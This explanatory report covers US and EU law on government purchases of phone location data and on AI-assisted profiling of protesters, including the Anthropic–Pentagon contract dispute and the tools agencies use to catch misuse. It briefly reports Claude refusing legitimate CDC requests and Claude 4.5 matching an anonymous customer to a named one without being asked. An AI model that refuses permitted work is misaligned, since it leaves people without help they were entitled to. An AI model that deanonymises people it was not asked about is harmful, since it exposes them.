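The wording of *Chatrie* offers support both for and against treating a government purchase of data as a search. Early in the opinion, Kagan writes that police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information", which describes an order, not a sale. Later she writes more broadly of the government accessing location records. She also rejects the idea that, just by using their phones normally, people share private information with companies that can then freely pass it to the government. Laperruque and Ringrose conclude that it would make little sense for privacy protection to depend on whether the government paid. But Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* reads the ruling as narrow and finds nothing in it about purchases. The narrow reading is the safer description of the law today, although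 the case for treating a purchase as a search is clearly stronger than it was before June.

Courts are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Agencies keep their purchases secret, so few people learn that they have anything to challenge, and *Chatrie* reached the Supreme Court seven years after the robbery. Purchases also lack the check that Google provided in that case, because a broker that is paid for its data has little reason to object. According to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's separate opinion, officers first asked for more data and account details on all 19 phones, and cut the list only because Google insisted.

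Congress could close the gap more quickly. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would ban federal agencies, including the Defense Department, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. It passed the House in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, also bipartisan, would require a warrant when law enforcement agencies buy data, according to Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance*. Just Security reported that this second bill was still pending in July 2026, and neither bill seems to have become law since. Any bill that hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

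Either bill would probably stop the protest search, because *Chatrie* now requires a warrant for even an hour of phone location data and the agency has no crime to show a judge. Reformers have often tried to attach such limits to the renewal of Section 702, a law that lets the US collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants. On June 11 the House failed to pass a short extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported, and Section 702 lapsed that month. But collection continues under earlier court approvals, which reduces the pressure on Congress to reach a deal.

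In 2025, Montana became the first state to bar its own agencies from buying sensitive data, including location data, that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. Congress had not passed a similar ban, and Montana's law does not bind federal agencies working in the state.

US intelligence agencies have some rules of their own. The 2024 framework for commercially available information, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued, calls for extra protection when a data set is "sensitive". Just Security describes two tests for this, either of which is enough:

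- The data contain a "substantial" volume of Americans' personally identifiable information.
- They contain more than a "de minimis" (trivial) volume of Americans' activities that establish a pattern of life over an extended period.

A month of locations for 200,000 phones should easily pass the second test. An agency could more easily dispute the first by claiming, as ICE does, that an advertising ID does not identify anyone.

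The main complaint about the framework is that each agency applies these tests to itself. The agency decides what counts as a substantial volume and whether a month is an extended period. It also chooses the safeguards, which may include written approval, restricted access or deleting Americans' details. The framework does not specify that location data are sensitive, although it came out six years after *Carpenter*. An agency that applied it conscientiously might decide not to buy the data, but the framework would also let it buy them with a signed justification on file. ICE and local police are not intelligence agencies, so the framework does not cover them.

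### Combination

American law barely addresses the joining of records that the government already holds lawfully. The main attempt to change this is the mosaic theory, which began as an argument for government secrecy and which judges later used to limit government surveillance. In 2010 the appeals court that first heard the *Jones* case, about the car that police had tracked for 28 days, held that a series of government actions could be a search even if no single action was one, because a month of someone's movements reveals far more than any single trip. In 2012 five Supreme Court justices, in two separate opinions, accepted similar reasoning for long-term tracking, and *Carpenter* built on their view.

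Orin Kerr, a law professor, set out the best-known criticism in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Courts had always judged each police action separately, so an officer could know in advance whether a step was lawful. Under the mosaic theory, an officer might take 20 lawful steps and find that the 21st had turned them all into a search. Kerr also asked how long surveillance can last before it becomes a search, and which kinds of surveillance judges should add together. These are serious problems for an officer deciding whether to apply for a warrant.

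In *Chatrie*, the majority used similar questions to argue for more protection. If police could get six hours of data without a warrant, Kagan asked, could an officer request six hours, wait 30 minutes, and request another six? Could state and federal investigators each get six hours? Because nobody could answer, the majority protected phone locations from the first minute. The opinion still relies partly on the mosaic idea, since the justices worried about the complete record police could choose from, but protection no longer depends on how much of that record they take.

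This solves the problem only for phone locations. Justice Samuel Alito points out in his dissent that bank records can also reveal donations to a political group or payments to an abortion clinic, yet *Miller* still lets police get them without a warrant. He raises the same issue with Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. Alito offers these examples as reasons not to extend *Carpenter*, but they also show how much of a person's life the government could reconstruct from records the Constitution may not protect. Justice Neil Gorsuch would avoid the issue by asking whether the records are the person's own property. This might not help the protesters much, because many apps' terms allow the company to sell the data.

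In the invented case, the model uses address records to match names to the phones. Voter lists and property registers are open to the public or easy to buy in many places, and the Supreme Court has never treated combining such records as a search in itself. A lawyer for the protesters would do better to challenge the purchase of the location data.

A few statutes regulate the matching of records. The 1988 amendments to the Privacy Act require federal agencies to sign written agreements and notify the public before they run certain comparisons of computer records. These rules mainly cover checks on government benefits and federal payrolls, such as looking for people who claim a benefit while drawing a salary. They do not cover comparing purchased phone location data with a voter list.

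### Use

The rule most likely to help the protesters applies after the purchase. The Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed partly in response to political spying by the government, forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, including the right to protest. Even the CIA cannot exempt itself from this provision. A list of everyone who attended a demonstration is the kind of record Congress had in mind.

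The ban has an exception for records that fall within an authorised law enforcement activity, and courts have often read it broadly. The agency might say it was looking for people who planned violence. The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, and people can sue only if they find out the list exists. The provision may well make the search illegal, but it might not prevent it.

Intelligence agencies' general rules, based on Executive Order 12333, also require a foreign intelligence purpose or a similar reason for collecting information about Americans. Just Security warns that this purpose has become easier to claim because the Trump administration has designated some foreign groups as terrorist organisations, including alleged affiliates of the antifa movement in Europe. An agency could cite a protest organiser's contact with such a group, however slight, as a reason to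 look at everyone at the protest.

Until June 2026, the Biden administration's 2024 framework for AI in national security also banned agencies from using AI to profile or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights. The ban would have applied directly to a model that lists protesters, although the word "solely" left some room for argument. Just Security described the framework's rules as an important step but criticized them for giving agencies too much discretion and relying almost entirely on internal oversight.

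President Trump rescinded them on June 5 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum bars agencies from using AI to censor speech or to "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. But the ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't restrict the government's data purchases if the government considers them lawful, and the memorandum states that nobody can enforce it in court. The privacy group EPIC called its assurances "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* is more favorable, and credits the memorandum with requiring speed and safeguards together.

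The memorandum left important details to a later policy on how agencies must govern their use of AI in national security systems. Officials had 90 days, until September 3, to issue it, but it is not clear whether they have. Press coverage of the memorandum seems to come mostly from June, and no public text of the policy has attracted notice. The policy is meant to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as is appropriate, so it could still restore some safeguards.

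Time limits on keeping data offer some protection too, but AI may weaken them. After five years, agencies normally have to delete most information about Americans that they pick up in foreign intelligence work, unless a senior official decides in writing that it serves an intelligence purpose. Just Security points out that this limit worked partly because nobody had time to justify keeping much. A model could draft thousands of justifications for the official to sign. Analysts may also keep more material in the hope that a future model will find something in it.

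### Europe

European law regulates each use of personal data, whether or not it counts as a search. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to companies and most public bodies. Its principle of purpose limitation requires an organisation to say why it is collecting data and bars it from later using them for an incompatible purpose. To judge compatibility, the organisation must consider how closely the two purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive they are and how the new use could affect people. Using locations that people shared with a weather app to compile a list of protesters would fail on all four factors.

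The GDPR also covers combining data, because joining two data sets is a use that needs its own legal basis. It gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions, and in 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that special protection extends to data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. A record that a phone was at a political rally would probably qualify.

A separate EU directive from 2016 covers the police. It lets them process data on political opinions only when strictly necessary, and normally only if a law authorises it. The directive also accepts as a ground that people have made their opinions public, and police might argue that the protesters did so by marching. That could justify noting who spoke from the stage, but it is a poor argument for buying a month of data on everyone's movements. National laws can still make exceptions to purpose limitation for crime and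 security if they are necessary and proportionate, so the answer may vary between countries.

Since February 2025, another EU law, the AI Act, has banned AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. The ban is aimed at services like Clearview AI. It would not affect the protest search, which uses phones rather than faces, but it could stop police from building their own face index to name people in photographs of the crowd. The Act also bans using biometric data, such as faces, to infer someone's political opinions, but that ban does not cover inferring them from phone locations.

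Most of these rules do not apply to intelligence services. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so the GDPR does not govern how those services use data, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security. The services must still comply with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires surveillance to have a clear legal basis and safeguards against abuse.

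The company that sells the data is bound by the GDPR even when the customer is a spy agency. This has not kept such data off the market, as the brokers' free samples of Belgian locations showed. Hungary's intelligence services, which already have Webloc, could probably run the protest search without breaking the GDPR or the AI Act, even if a broker had broken the GDPR to supply the data.

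## Controls in models, contracts and access rules

Many searches that combine personal data are legal. Companies that build AI models, hold the data or run the software that joins records can still refuse to help, and investigators can set limits for themselves. These companies and investigators can tighten or loosen such controls much faster than legislators can change a statute.

### What AI developers forbid and what they can see

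AI developers make customers accept a usage policy. Anthropic's 2025 policy bans tracking a person's location or communications without consent. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans profiling people by compiling their "private or sensitive information" without permission. That wording leaves unclear whether the ban covers a profile built entirely from public posts.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two further protections in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, and the company runs software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Refusals probably deter casual users most, since a determined user can try another model. They can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from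 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A model could also refuse an analyst who asks about centrifuge parts to catch a smuggler.

Refusals work poorly against profiling because each step looks harmless on its own. A reporter checking a source and a man looking for his former partner may both ask a model to summarise someone's posts or say where a photograph was taken, and neither request reveals its purpose. Sometimes there is no suspicious request to refuse, as when Claude 4.5 matched an anonymous customer to a named one during an ordinary analysis.

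Developers can learn more by watching an account over time. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably run from China, whose users wanted help with code and sales pitches for a tool that monitored social media for protests in the West. The tool seemed to run on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, so the ban would not have disabled it. In October 2025 it reported banning other accounts that it linked to China. One user had asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government. OpenAI wrote that the model had returned only publicly available information.

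These reports show that monitoring catches some people, but not how many it misses. Monitoring also lets a company's software, and sometimes its staff, examine what customers type. A journalist with a confidential source has good reason to avoid that by running an open-weight model privately. A stalker can do the same, and then the developer cannot see the requests, close an account or restore the model's refusals if someone has removed them.

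### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

A government customer can press a developer to loosen its restrictions. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using a special version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

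Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that agencies already relied on Claude for tasks such as intelligence analysis. His objection about surveillance partly concerned commercial data. He warned that AI could assemble the records agencies buy into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale" (quoted in Just Security). He also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

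The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. But the Pentagon does not count buying data as surveillance, so the two sides meant different things by "mass surveillance." An agency that bought a month of phone locations to list protesters would probably have broken Anthropic's limit, while the Pentagon could have called the purchase lawful.

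The Pentagon also objected to a company having any say over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had expected officers to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. That would be a serious problem in a crisis. Writing for a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain whether their tools will work.

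On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use a wartime production law to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He would be treating the company as a danger in the first case and as indispensable in the second. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

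The disputed clause was a weak control on surveillance. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model the Pentagon was already running. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores. The company would have learned of a breach only if someone had told it.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. Google followed in April, and Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar "any lawful purpose" terms. The table is based on the wording that OpenAI published and on press reports of Google's contract.

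| Developer | Limit on domestic surveillance | Control of the safety filters | If the government crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | No mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic trains the model but cannot alter it once deployed | Anthropic cannot see the prompts |
| OpenAI | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with bought data | OpenAI | OpenAI can look for breaches and end the contract |
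| Google | The model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Google has no veto over lawful decisions |

The first version of OpenAI's agreement restricted only the monitoring of "private information", which did not rule out data from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). After a backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the amended terms, which expressly cover "commercially acquired" personal data. They also exclude the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, unless they sign a new agreement. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and runs its own filters on them, so it has a much better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had.

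The amended clause bans only "deliberate" tracking, and Laperruque (2026) thinks that word could undo much of the ban, as he explains in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*. When the military buys data in bulk under its foreign intelligence rules, it treats its collection of any Americans' data as incidental. If 1% of the 98 million people who downloaded the Muslim prayer app were Americans, the military could have obtained the locations of nearly a million Americans without "deliberately" tracking anyone. Laperruque also notes that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already has. An excluded intelligence agency might also ask another part of the Pentagon to run a search for it.

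Critics told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon could rewrite the policies the contract relies on. OpenAI answers that the contract locks in the laws and policies as they stand today. The published text supports OpenAI's claim better for weapons than for surveillance, because the weapons clause cites a directive by its date, while the surveillance clause refers only to "applicable" directives.

Google's terms are looser. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes a sentence from them that rules out domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". That condition may apply only to the weapons, but a government lawyer could argue that it also permits mass surveillance supervised by a person. Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions",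 according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

### Two rulings on the supply chain label

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so two courts reviewed the decision. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had illegally punished it for its criticism. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic hostile. Two days after writing it, he emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin struck down the label and the wider bans but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

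On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and that the majority held that motive is irrelevant. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version.

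The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, but the rulings conflict on free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for other business.

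The appeals ruling matters for every developer that builds limits into a model. If training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation, then arguably so can OpenAI's filters, which the company can update while the Pentagon is using the system. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That risk weakens OpenAI's right to end its contract.

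On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the request by November 20, when Morse's article appeared.

Civilian agencies eventually moved the other way. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a clause that would have let agencies use AI for "any lawful" purpose. Gibson Dunn (2026) notes that the clause would also have barred AI systems from refusing a task because of the supplier's policies. According to Jenner & Block, a revised draft in June dropped both provisions. This could matter more to residents than the Pentagon dispute, because agencies such as ICE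 are civilian.

### Catching misuse inside an agency

Agencies rely on controls in the software that joins their records to stop an officer from looking up a neighbour, because a contract with a developer does little to prevent this. The software can require a reason for each search, show officers only the records they need for their jobs, log every search, and delete data after a set date.

A log helps only if nobody can edit it undetected. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so the codes no longer match if an entry is changed later. Someone who controls the entire log could recompute all the codes, so an outside body should hold a copy of the latest one.

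Checking access logs has exposed some misuse. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told the Senate about twelve cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. In one, a member of the military searched for six email addresses of a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and an audit found the searches four days later. But another man had listened to the calls of foreign women for about five years and came under suspicion only when one of them told a government employee about her fears. In 2016 an Associated Press investigation found more than 325 cases over three years in which US police staff resigned or were fired or suspended for misusing databases. Neither source can show how much misuse went undetected.

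Officers can also lie about their reasons. The Wichita Eagle reported in 2024 that a police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, had used licence plate cameras 228 times to follow his former girlfriend and her new partner. He had entered reasons such as "missing child". The system accepted every search, though its log later let investigators count them. Requiring a case number makes lying harder because an auditor can look the number up.

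Auditing need not take much staff time. The Los Angeles police ran 1,319 searches on their Cobwebs system in 2023. If each check took ten minutes, reviewing them all would take about 220 hours, and reviewing a random tenth would take 22. A one-in-ten sample has a 10% chance of including any particular search, but a 65% chance of including at least one of ten improper searches by the same officer. If the officer had made 228 such searches, the sample would almost certainly include some. Sampling is therefore a good way to find officers who misuse the system repeatedly, but it would usually miss an officer who improperly looks up a single address.

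Outsiders sometimes notice questionable searches that an agency does not regard as misuse. In 2025 404 Media obtained logs showing that a Texas officer had searched a national network of license-plate cameras for a woman who "had an abortion". The officer had stated the reason openly, so an internal check for missing or false reasons would not have flagged the search. The sheriff said the search was for the woman's safety.

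The executive branch writes the rules for searching data that intelligence agencies collect abroad under Executive Order 12333, and it checks its own compliance. The FBI needs little more than a "valid purpose" to search these data for Americans, according to Just Security. The article proposes that Congress make agencies show that their limits on searching and keeping data still work once a language model can read everything. Deletion dates work only if an agency can find every copy, and ICE could not be sure it had done so with the Medicaid file.

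### Sharing data without exposing people

Data holders can also choose who gets access. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from large online platforms. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. These requirements keep out anonymous harassers but also exclude most freelance investigators. Platforms may also resist. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

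Delaying access works better for some kinds of data than others. Someone mapping a smuggling network can usually work with ship positions that are a month old. A stalker wants to know where a person is today, so a month's delay on phone locations would remove much of their value to him. A delay would not protect a home address, which stays the same for years. Making phone locations coarser would add little protection, as de Montjoye and colleagues found.

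A stronger method is to answer questions about the data without releasing any records. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds random noise to each answer. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For a simple count of people, the usual noise changes the answer by 1/ε on average. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65 and the average error is two people.

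If an analyst asks how many phones were at a port last month and the true answer is 3,000, noise that shifts the answer by two makes no difference. But if a stalker asks how many phones spent last night at a particular house, the true answer may be one, and the same noise hides it. Repeating a question weakens the protection, because the average of 100 answers with independent noise would usually be within about 0.3 of the truth. The system therefore has to limit the total number of questions, which is inconvenient for honest researchers who have many.

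Someone who needs to know whether a particular company bought a centrifuge part can't use noisy data, so private set intersection is more suitable. It uses encryption to let two parties find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. A nonprofit could compare its list of suspected front companies with a bank's customers. The bank would learn only which of its own customers were on the list, so an innocent company with no account there would not come to its attention. The simplest versions find only exact matches, so they would miss a company that used a different version of its name. A dishonest party could also submit a list of people it wanted to look up, so someone has to approve the lists.

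### Rules for investigators

The best-known professional code is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the University of California, Berkeley's Human Rights Center and the UN human rights office published in 2020. It is for investigators of war crimes and human rights abuses whose evidence may be used in court. It tells them to assess the risks to everyone involved before they start, collect only what is relevant, and preserve each item so that others can check nobody has altered it.

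Palmieri and colleagues found that none of the AI systems they studied saved copies of the pages they relied on. Preserving sources would fix this. The rule on relevance is harder to apply to an agent, because it tends to read everything it finds before anyone knows what is relevant. An investigator could tell the agent to discard details about relatives and bystanders, but would then have to check that it had done so.

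The protocol is voluntary, and following it takes time and storage. The main reason to follow it is that courts and editors may otherwise reject the work, so it does nothing to restrain anonymous harassers.

### Telling a front company from a former partner

Making AI models refuse requests is a poor way to protect private people without hindering nonproliferation work. Requests that threaten someone's privacy can resemble those made for nonproliferation research, and questions about weapons parts may look more alarming than questions about a woman's holiday photographs. Controls on data can be more precise because they can treat companies and people differently. A trade database could give exact answers about firms but leave out individuals shipping their furniture abroad. Its operator could also record searches and require customers to use their real names.

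One-person companies are the hard cases for access rules. A front company may have no office except its director's flat, and that address may be the only link to another front company. Britain lets directors keep their home addresses off the public register, which protects them from harassers but also hides such links. A registry could tell an approved investigator whether two companies' directors live at the same address without revealing the address. This would work only if the directors had given the registry their real addresses.
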